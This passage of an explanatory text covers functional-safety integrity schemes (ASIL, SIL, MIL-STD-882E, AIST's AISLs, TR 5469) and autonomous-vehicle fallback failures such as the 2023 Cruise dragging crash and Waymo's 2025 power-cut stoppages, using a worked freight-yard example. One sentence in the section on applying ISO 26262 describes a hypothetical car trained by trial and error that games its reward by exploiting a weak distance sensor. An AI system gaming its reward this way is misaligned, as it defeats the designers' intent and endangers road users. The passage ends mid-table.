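A success rate alone is not enough to assign a class. Engineers would also have to state the operating conditions, type of fault, scene and time limit, and record how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, begin the manoeuvre and reach its final position. They would base the class on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate.

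The most useful part of the proposal is a comparison between the fallback as designed and what the vehicle can achieve in a given situation:

ΔT = achievable class − designed class.

Suppose a yard truck is designed to pull into a marked bay after a camera failure, which is T1. On Friday afternoons the bays are full, so the truck can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is 1, so the operator would have to qualify the claim, gather more evidence, or exclude Friday afternoons from the operating domain. If the gap were 2 or more, the claim would be invalid for those conditions until the operator changed the design or the operating domain.

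Shinde and colleagues combine transferability with predictability, which is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Poor predictability adds 1 or 2 to the transferability class, up to 3, and the resulting scale matches C0 to C3. A truck in T1 that turns without warning might therefore score 2 or 3.

The proposal is unclear about what this score would change. It would inform the controllability rating, and in ISO 26262 a better rating can lower the required integrity level. Yet Shinde and colleagues say they do not propose to relax integrity levels. They also prohibit counting a fallback twice, once to improve the rating and again to meet the resulting requirement.

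ISO has not adopted the proposal, which comes mostly from industry. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck, though they present the paper as their personal views. The paper contains no test data from vehicles or simulations. The thresholds between classes have not been calibrated, and nobody has compared the combined score with real accidents.

Collecting the evidence would also be a large task. Showing a success rate above 99% takes 299 trials without a failure, so testing six types of fault under each of five sets of operating conditions would require 8,970 successful trials. The trials would have to be independent of the simulations used to develop the driving function, because otherwise both could share the same mistaken assumptions.

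### Cruise in San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A fallback can cause harm even when the vehicle carries it out as designed. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what happened next in an analysis that Cruise filed with California's utilities regulator.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
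|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.8 s | She lands in front of the Cruise car |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.8 s | It stops, then almost immediately moves off again |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to its final stop |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. However, an alert driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

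The second movement was a fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision-detection subsystem chose between pulling out of traffic and staying put, based on factors such as what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The subsystem wrongly inferred a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the software did not accept the position because of a labelling error in its map.

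The car chose its fallback using the same object tracking that it used for driving, so the tracking error affected both. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision subsystem relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the track did not show her true position. A checker with its own way of detecting a person under the car might have prevented the second movement. A much simpler check, which compared the rotation of the wheels and needed no information about people, ended that movement.

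Maintenance records showed no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand. A manoeuvre that drags someone creates an unacceptable new risk, so in that situation it is T3 on the transferability scale, whatever class its designers intended.

Cruise estimated that the subsystem could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over 5 million miles before the crash. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%, so road testing could easily have missed the problem. The company recalled the software in all 950 units and said the updated software would have kept the car where it first stopped.

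Remote staff had little chance to help. According to Cruise's internal interview notes, one remote-assistance operator saw that the car was already pulling over, and the sequence ended within 9 seconds of the impact.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Staying put would have been right for the Cruise car, but it can also be harmful. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

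The company's account does not give the number of cars that stopped. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

A stopped robotaxi may pose little danger to its passengers but still delay help for someone else. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text message the mayor sent to Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco's agencies counted three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response, but said their records could not give a complete picture. At a conference before the same regulator, Waymo described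 a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Emergency services also had trouble reaching the company during the backlog of requests from its cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. The city needed this hotline to get the cars moved.

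Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction helps find the cause, but the cars' software and the remote staff formed one system. Even if each request for confirmation was sensible, there were more requests than the staff could handle.

### The load on remote staff

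In remote assistance, people at a distance help an automated vehicle when it cannot determine what to do. This works well if vehicles need help at different times. A power cut, flood or storm makes many of them need help at once, which is a common-cause failure of the whole fleet's fallback.

The yard's supervisor could face the same problem. Suppose a truck stops whenever its camera and scanner disagree, and he needs 30 seconds to judge the pictures. In normal weather, the scanner misses a person in about five encounters a day, and he can easily handle the resulting stops. In fog, the devices disagree so often that each truck stops after every 5 minutes of driving. He can release only two trucks a minute, so the yard settles at 10 trucks driving and 40 waiting, each for about 20 minutes. A second supervisor would cut the number waiting to 30, and a third to 20.

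The operator could instead reduce the number of requests. Waymo says it is giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but each request was also a safety check, so the company needs evidence that the cars make good decisions without it. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup capacity for a catastrophic failure.

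Extra staff may not clear a jam if they deal with each car separately. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, so someone would have had to move particular cars first. In the yard, the supervisor would need a map of all the waiting trucks as well as the pictures from each one.

A stopped vehicle may not stay in a safe state, either. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymos ran out of charge in holiday traffic in July 2026 and blocked the road for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

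Someone eventually has to move a stranded vehicle. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, the city and Waymo agreed after the power cut that the company had relied too much on first responders to do this. The yard's operator could have a tow vehicle and a trained driver available on each shift, and choose stopping places that leave the fire lane clear. The trucks' parking brakes would also have to hold without power and have a manual release so that a truck with a flat battery can be moved.

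## Integrity levels

The yard's engineers cannot check every part of a truck with the same care, so they need a rule for which parts deserve the most. An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must build and check a safety function. They base it on how severe an accident would be and, depending on the scheme, how likely the accident is and whether a person could still prevent it.

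An integrity level is a requirement and does not measure how safe the finished product is. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the automotive version as the degree of rigour needed to reduce a risk. A brake controller can receive the strictest level before anyone has written its code, and it keeps that level even if the engineers build it badly. A supplier who advertises a component with a high level is claiming to have met that level's requirements, and an assessor still has to check the claim.

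### ASILs in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A (least strict) to D (most strict). Analysts rate a hazardous event's severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C), then look up the ASIL in a table. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* reduces the table to a sum of the three class numbers.

| S + E + C | Level |
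|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less, or any class is 0 | No ASIL |

Where no ASIL applies, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Of the 36 combinations of severity, exposure and controllability classes without a zero, 18 are rated QM, and only the worst is rated ASIL D.

Suppose a software fault makes a car accelerate by itself while pedestrians are crossing ahead. A collision could kill one of them (S3), and drivers meet pedestrians on almost every trip through town (E4). *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on hazard analysis, gives the same ratings using simple rules. The rules assign S3 to any accident with a pedestrian or cyclist, and start from E4 on urban roads and motorways and E3 in car parks. Controllability depends on who can brake. The shares of drivers below are invented.

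| Situation | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town street, 95% of drivers brake in time | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Town street, nobody at the wheel | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Car park, 95% of drivers brake in time | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |

The analysts then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not accelerate unless the driver requests it". *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that every hazardous event with an ASIL needs such a goal, and engineers derive all later safety requirements from these goals. A goal that covers several situations takes the strictest of their levels, so the car with a driver needs ASIL C even though the car park alone would need only ASIL B. The requirements for the pedal sensor and the motor software inherit that level.

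Less dangerous faults have lower levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists failed brake lights and failed front or rear cameras under ASIL B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides under ASIL A. According to the paper, some of these systems will probably move to higher levels as cars become more automated and drivers less able to help.

Changing any one rating by a single class can change the ASIL by a level, so the ASIL depends on accurate judgements. In the *SAFARI* benchmark, simple rules beat 12 of 18 language-model configurations on severity and 13 on controllability, but none on exposure. On the ASIL itself, the best configuration, which used GPT-5.5, scored only 0.261, and the rules scored 0.171. Language models may help to draft a hazard analysis, but these scores are too low to let them assign the ratings alone.

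### SILs in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and industries have developed their own versions of it. IEC 61508 has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has a band of failure rates that depends on how often the safety function has to act.

| Level | Acts at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
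|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

One way to choose the level is a risk graph, a branching diagram with four questions:

- How bad would the consequences be, from a minor injury to many deaths?
- Are people in the danger zone rarely or often?
- Can they avoid the harm under certain conditions, or hardly ever?
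- How likely is the dangerous event if the safety function is absent?

The last answer, about how likely the event is, shifts the result by one level at a time. In the standard's example graph, a path that ends at SIL 3 when the event is fairly likely ends at SIL 2 when it is unlikely and at SIL 1 when it is very unlikely. The mildest paths need no special safety function. On the most severe paths, a single safety system is not enough. The graph is a template, so each industry has to define terms such as "rarely" and "fairly likely" before using it.

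A SIL is defined only by the probability of failure, which is why Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* calls SILs one-dimensional and ASILs three-dimensional. But the risk graph used to assign a SIL considers much the same factors as an ASIL's severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C).

A more important difference is that engineers using IEC 61508 can first decide how much rarer an accident has to become and then work out how reliable the safety function must be. If a rarely needed function has to make an accident 500 times rarer, it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 2. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 26262 merges risk reduction and integrity when it sets an ASIL. This has worked for driver assistance, but the paper keeps the two separate for automated driving, where the technology is new.

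### The yard's figures and the SIL bands

People cross a truck's path ten times in an eight-hour day, or 1.25 times an hour, so the detection function belongs in the per-hour column. The camera misses 1 person in 10,000. The scanner also misses 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses if the two sensors fail independently, and 1 in 5 if they share causes of failure.

| Protection | Dangerous misses per operating hour | Compared with the bands |
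|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.5 times the upper limit for SIL 1 |
| Camera and independent scanner | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | Within SIL 1 |
| Camera and scanner with shared causes | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 times the upper limit for SIL 1 |

The column for the chance of failing when needed covers only functions that act at most once a year, and the camera has to act 3,650 times a year. Using that column for the camera's one miss in 10,000 encounters would wrongly suggest SIL 3.

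The engineers would reach the same conclusion if they treated the scanner as the only safety function and the camera as ordinary control equipment. Each truck's camera misses someone about once in 2.7 years, so the scanner would rarely have to act and the first column would apply. A scanner that fails in 1 of 100 cases would then be just inside SIL 1, and one that fails in 1 of 5 would be outside every band.

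Even the favourable figure does not make the function SIL 1. The calculation covers only detection, whereas a safety function includes everything needed to stop the truck, such as the controller and the brakes. In addition, the failure-rate bands are for random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, but a learned detector's misses come mostly from weaknesses in its design or training. For such weaknesses, the standard prescribes development and checking methods, which must be followed as part of the SIL. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) notes that IEC 61508 requires techniques for software, rather than an average failure probability, because such a probability is hard to set.

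The figure of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour also needs evidence. By the rule of three, the yard would need 2.4 million hours, or about 16 years, without a double miss to support it. About two years without one would be enough to show that the rate is below the upper limit for SIL 1. Whether SIL 1 is strict enough for a truck that can kill someone is a separate question for the hazard analysis.

### Software control in MIL-STD-882E

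The US Department of Defense takes a different approach in MIL-STD-882E, its standard for system safety. For most hazards, engineers combine severity with probability. Under the standard, this is not sufficient for software, whose failure probability is hard to estimate, so engineers combine severity with the software's degree of control over dangerous equipment. This gives a criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5.

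| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to act, or an operator must react at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant and fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the command, and several safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
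| 4. Influential: the software informs decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator's response | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A death counts as catastrophic and a permanent partial disability as critical. In the yard, a camera detector that controls the brakes alone is in category 1, and adding the scanner moves it to category 2. This lowers the required rigour for an accident in which a worker could lose a hand, but not for one that could kill him. A display is also in category 2 if it shows the supervisor an undetected worker and the supervisor must press stop immediately. Relying on the supervisor therefore lowers the required rigour no more than adding the scanner does.

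### AIST's AI safety levels

AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), the third edition in English, defines seven AI safety levels (AISLs) specifically for learned components. AISLs 4 to 1 correspond roughly to SILs 4 to 1. AISLs 0.2, 0.1 and 0 subdivide the range below SIL 1, because many uses of machine learning carry only small risks that industrial safety standards do not grade.

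| Worst expected harm | Unavoidable | Avoidable via human oversight | Human check or manual operation always needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous deaths of several people | IEC 61508 | IEC 61508 | IEC 61508 |
| Death or injury of one person | IEC 61508 | IEC 61508 | IEC 61508 |
| Injury causing permanent disability | IEC 61508 | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Serious injury | IEC 61508 | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
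| Minor injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| None | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

"IEC 61508" means engineers must first apply that standard, or a similar one for their industry, and convert the component's SIL into the AISL with the same number. The second row presumably concerns accidents that could kill, since the rows below it cover other injuries.

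Suppose a yard truck could break a worker's leg but was too light to kill anyone. If nobody could prevent the accident, engineers would have to apply IEC 61508. If a supervisor could stop the truck, its detector would need AISL 1. If the truck never moved until a person had confirmed that the path was clear, AISL 0.2 would be enough, even though the detector and the possible injury would be the same.

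The parallel table for economic harm has the same columns.

| Worst expected damage | Unavoidable | Avoidable via human oversight | Human check or manual operation always needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens the company's survival | (AISL 4) | (AISL 3) | AISL 2 |
| Seriously disrupts the business | (AISL 3) | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Concrete and too large to ignore | AISL 2 | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Slightly lower profit | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
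| None | AISL 0.1 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

Oddly, the two tables together require AISL 1 both for an unavoidable slight drop in profit and for a serious injury that a supervisor could prevent.

AIST does not expect anyone to assign level 3 or 4 directly to a learned component. If the analysis results in one of these levels, engineers should redesign the system so that safety depends less on the component. In the yard, they could have the scanner stop the truck and use the camera only to make driving smoother.

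A milder form of redesign lowers the level by one if conventional software monitors and corrects the learned component's output, and engineers have assured the quality of that software by established methods. Neighbouring SIL bands differ by a factor of ten, so by analogy the monitor should stop at least nine out of ten dangerous errors. The yard's scanner would do much better than that if it failed independently of the learned component, but because the two share causes of failure, it stops only four out of five, so its own quality is not enough to justify the lower level.

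The fourth edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第4版* (2023), appeared in Japanese in December 2023 and keeps both tables. It leaves the criteria for levels 3 and 4 for the future. The tables have no column for frequency, but the new edition lets engineers use a risk assessment to adjust the level where the corresponding SIL depends on how often an event occurs. The web page for AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* lists this edition as the latest, with an English version still to come. AIST's *マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), a separate guideline for AI that combines images and text, builds on the 2023 edition without replacing it.

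### Learned components in Japanese plants

Three Japanese ministries and agencies, working through the Liaison Council, have adapted the AIST scheme for use in oil and chemical plants. Their guidelines predate AIST's latest editions and are stricter about human involvement.

| Worst harm | Output takes effect directly | A person confirms the output first | Output only informs a person's own decision |
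|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or many serious injuries | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Serious or minor injury | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 |
| Very slight injury | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Very slight injury that the victim can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| None | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

Financial damage can also determine the row. Direct damage of 100 million yen or more belongs in the top row, and 10 million yen or more in the second. The table omits frequency and is based on the cautious assumption that the event is likely in every row.

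For a possible serious injury, AIST accepts level 0.2 if a person always checks the output. The plant guidelines require a full SIL assessment in that case, and allow level 0.2 only if the person makes the decision and the software just supplies information. If the assessment assigns SIL 2 or higher to the learned component, the operator must change the design. If it assigns SIL 1, the component needs AISL 1, but the guidelines warn that AISL 1 does not make it fit for use as a SIL 1 component, which still requires conformity with IEC 61508.

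In one worked example, software looks for early signs of trouble in a plant's sensor data, about 20 minutes to a few days ahead. It provisionally needs only level 0.1 for avoiding harm. In another, software predicts how equipment will deteriorate, while a separate sensor detects dangerous malfunctions. If this independent system guarantees safety, the learned component needs no level for avoiding harm, and the operator can concentrate on how well it performs.

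The Liaison Council distinguishes such independent systems from a mechanism that corrects the learned component's output. The correcting mechanism can lower the AISL by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, but only if it runs all the time and its designers based it on a SIL assessment. If it is software, they must pay special attention to its independence. The yard's scanner can brake on its own, so it resembles the independent system if the engineers developed it to a functional-safety standard.

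### Credit for human control

All four schemes can require less rigour when a person is able to intervene. This is risky because when a machine rarely fails, people supervise it worst and designers are most tempted to rely on their supervision. Boeing's rating of MCAS relied on pilots being able to intervene.

Successive SIL bands differ by a factor of ten, which suggests that a person can make up for a drop of one level only by preventing at least 90% of the harm. People in three of the studies described earlier prevented much less.

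| People | Share of failures they handled | Failures reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Very experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | 45.5% | 1.8 |
| Waymo's trained operators, by simulation | 62% | 2.6 |
| Drivers supervising a car on a test track | 72% | 3.6 |
| Needed to make up for one level | 90% | 10 |

These tasks differ from each other and from watching trucks, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular product. Still, they make it unwise to assume 90% without a test.

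Defenders of ISO 26262 can reply that it already requires this. A hazard moves from C3 to C2, and its ASIL drops by one letter, only if at least 90% of the people involved can avoid the harm. All three groups in the table would be rated C3, which does not lower the ASIL. On this view, the problem is unsupported ratings, not the scheme.

The reply is correct about the rule, but the ratings are hard to support. They are based on a driver who is fit to drive, and someone who has watched an almost faultless system for half an hour may no longer be fit. A manufacturer that tests alert volunteers could therefore obtain a C2 rating that its customers' performance would not justify.

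The credit for human control is also smaller when no driver is present. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing automated driving, notes that other road users often have little ability to control a dangerous event, so hazards of a driverless car would usually be rated C3. The remaining problem is systems where a person is still nominally in charge, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

If human control earned no credit, a parking aid that any driver can stop by touching the brake would need the same rigour as the software of a driverless car, and manufacturers might leave out useful functions because of the cost. This is a good reason to give credit for a human response that has been proven rather than assumed.

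The objection applies more strongly to AIST's table than to ISO 26262. The table's columns describe how people and software share the work but set no minimum success rate. A hazard could go in the "human oversight" column whether the supervisor stops 9 of 10 accidents or 1 of 10. The table reduces this problem by giving no automatic credit where someone could die, although the risk graph in IEC 61508 again depends partly on whether people can avoid the harm.

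The plant guidelines reduce the credit given for confirmation, but they also suggest redesigning a system to involve humans more if its required level is too high. An operator could follow this advice by adding a confirmation button that staff press out of habit. Information can also cause harm, as the radiologists' mistakes showed.

Engineers can avoid giving human supervision too much credit by rating each hazard twice, once with supervision and once without. If both ratings give the same level, supervision is an extra protection and its quality does not affect the level. If supervision lowers the level, engineers should use the lower level only after a realistic trial has shown that people succeed often enough. In the yard, the supervisor's stop command cannot protect a worker 12 m ahead of a truck moving at 5 m/s, so the engineers should set the level as if there were no supervisor.

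## Functional safety standards applied to learned components

An integrity level sets how much rigour a safety function needs, and a functional-safety standard lists the methods engineers must use to reach that level. ISO 26262 includes 75 techniques for software alone. These techniques suit programs that people write line by line, so engineers have had to work out which ones make sense for a neural network.

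### Five assumptions about software

Hardware can fail at random as it ages, so engineers calculate its failure rate. Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, which means that they come from mistakes in the specification or design and cause the same failure whenever the same conditions return. Standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 therefore aim to prevent these mistakes, or to find and remove them. This approach assumes that:

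- engineers can write a complete specification;
- they can trace each part of the design to a requirement, and each safety requirement to a hazard;
- a reviewer can read and understand the code;
- testers can tell how much of the program their tests have covered;
- engineers can remove a fault once they have found it.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), by Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo, examines how well machine learning fits the automotive standard. The ISO and IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), addresses similar questions for industry in general.

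Engineers can specify an emergency stop button completely, for example by requiring it to cut the power within 0.2 seconds, but they cannot completely specify how to recognise a person. Salay and colleagues point to evidence that rules only partly define human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. In machine learning, the training pictures replace the specification, and no set of pictures is complete. Engineers can still write a partial specification by listing the kinds of picture that the training set must contain, or by rejecting any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall as a false detection. Such a list would have covered the kneeling worker in the yard only if someone had thought to include kneeling people.

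Traceability is also difficult, because nobody can point to the part of a neural network that handles a particular danger. In a conventional program, engineers usually give each danger its own safeguard and test the safeguards separately. If the yard's engineers add pictures of kneeling workers to the training data, training may change weights that the network also uses to detect people in rain jackets. The problem is worst in an end-to-end design, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network has no separate units with fixed jobs, and retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs.

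Salay and colleagues also checked the standard's 75 techniques one by one. Of these, 34 concern individual software units, and about 40% of those 34 do not apply to a learned component. For example, a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a trained model. Other techniques need adapting, since a reviewer cannot walk through a neural network's weights as if they were lines of code. Testing at boundary values still works because it requires only the software's inputs and outputs. Fault injection, in which testers deliberately break connections or change weights, also still works. But most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply belong to the lower integrity levels. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the purpose of a technique, such as making the software clearer to reviewers, and accept any mature method that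 achieves it.

Test coverage also loses much of its value for learned components. In an ordinary program, a coverage report shows when no test has run the code that handles speeds above 20 km/h. But many neural networks perform nearly the same calculations for every picture, so the report can show almost complete coverage after a test with a single picture. TR 5469 explains that the structure of an ordinary program matches the structure of the problem to some degree, while that of most learned models does not.

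If a programmer types the wrong braking threshold, the fault is easy to remove. A learned component, by contrast, has a nonzero error rate from the start, and retraining can correct some errors while introducing others. Even retraining on the same data may produce a different model. Salay and colleagues conclude that engineers must expect periodic failures and design the system to tolerate them. They doubt that better training data alone could make errors rare enough for the higher integrity levels.

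Much of the standard still applies to learned components. They usually fail as other software does, by giving a wrong output for some input, so existing methods of failure analysis still work. These methods also cover some unusual failures. For example, a car that learns by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too close to others, might avoid the penalty by exploiting a weakness in its distance sensor. Engineers can trace this behaviour to a fault in the reward they designed. However, the standard's definition of a hazard covers only harm from malfunctions, so it leaves out harm that occurs because a driver stops paying attention when the automation works well.

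### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

India adopted TR 5469 without changes, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) sets out its classification scheme. The scheme has three technology classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
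- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify additional methods that would be.

The class depends on the available methods as well as the type of algorithm. A simple formula whose weights an engineer chose by hand may be in class I. A neural network could also be in class I if people could fully explain its behaviour, which they generally cannot do yet. One component can also contain elements from several classes. For example, the software library that runs a network's calculations may be in class I while the trained model is in class II or III.

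The second part of the scheme is the usage level, which describes the technology's role.

| Level | Role of the AI technology | Example in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-relevant system, with automatic decisions possible | A network brakes the truck for people |
| A2 | In a safety-relevant system, without automatic decisions | A network warns staff that the scanner's window is dirty |
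| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A network helps to design the scanner's braking rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A network suggests test scenarios to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network's driving changes how often the scanner has to brake |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network counts pallets on an isolated computer |

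Engineers can use class I technology under existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. For class III technology at those levels, TR 5469 identifies no set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. At level D, existing methods are sufficient for all three classes because the technology cannot affect the safety function. A model may continue learning in operation only at level D.

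Engineers with a class II component first choose the properties it should have at each of three stages: collecting data, training and operation. They then select methods for achieving each property and set criteria for accepting the results. For the test data, TR 5469 asks four questions, which the yard's engineers could apply to kneeling workers:

1. Does the test set contain people kneeling, and every other dangerous situation from the hazard analysis?
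2. Does it include the reasonable variations, such as workers kneeling in the rain or half behind a pallet?
3. Are there enough examples of each, and are they diverse enough?
4. Does the detector give the same answer when a picture changes in ways that should not matter?

The answer to the third question depends on how reliable the detector has to be. If it may miss no more than 1 kneeling worker in 1,000, the rule of three requires about 3,000 independent tests without a miss for 95% confidence. Testing twenty situations to the same target would require about 60,000 tests in total. Passing these tests would still not protect someone in a situation that the hazard analysis left out.

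TR 5469 presents its scheme as an example. As a technical report, it gives guidance rather than requirements, so a manufacturer cannot use it alone to show that a component is safe enough.

### The yard's camera and scanner

The laser scanner contains no learned component, so engineers can develop it under IEC 61508 in the usual way and do not need to give it a class.

The camera's usage level depends on its job. If the trucks rely on it to brake for people, its network is at level A1, and the trained model is in class II at best. The engineers would have to identify the extra methods and show that these methods reduce the risk enough. If they could not, the model would be in class III, and TR 5469 would offer no way to use it for this purpose.

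Suppose instead that the scanner alone is the safety function and the camera only helps the truck to drive smoothly. The camera is then at level C rather than level D, because the scanner has to stop the truck for every person the camera misses. If an update made the camera ten times worse and the scanner stayed the same, each truck's scanner would have to act between three and four times a year, too often for IEC 61508's category of rarely needed functions. Even if the two devices failed independently, together they would have 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour, slightly worse than the limit for SIL 1.

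The camera can also cause an accident that the scanner cannot prevent. If it triggers a stop by mistake, the braking may throw loose pipes onto a worker. One remedy is to let the camera trigger only gentle braking and leave hard braking to the scanner.

### IEC 61508 and artificial intelligence

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, includes artificial intelligence in its list of software techniques, but only for fault correction, in which a program predicts faults in a running system and responds to them. The standard makes no recommendation about this technique at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2 to 4. The entry has no guidance on developing a network that detects people.

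IEC had not published the third edition of IEC 61508 by mid-November 2026. According to IEC (2026), the final votes on Part 1 (general requirements) and Part 2 (hardware) closed on 13 November, and Part 3 (software) had reached the formal approval stage in June. IEC still listed Part 1 as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

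The new edition adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". The draft scope of Part 1, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, includes class I software, but it includes class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that builds on TR 5469. Class III appears only in a note, under which engineers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore sell the yard a camera computer with SIL 2 hardware even though the network running on it had no SIL.

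The draft of Part 3, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, lists all three classes in its scope and sets no condition for class II or III. This conflicts with Part 1, and the final text may resolve the conflict either way. Part 1's summary of changes describes the new material on AI as a clarification of the scope, with references to outside guidance, so the material is unlikely to explain how to build a safe neural network.

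For class II, that explanation has to come from TS 22440. The voting and comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, but committee drafts can still change substantially. If the third edition of IEC 61508 is published before the requirements in TS 22440 are final, it will refer developers of class II components to an unfinished document.

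### Four standards for road vehicles

Carmakers divide the work among several documents. The examples in the table are different reasons why an automated car might hit a pedestrian.

| Document | Main subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A camera cable breaks |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Low sun blinds a camera that works as designed |
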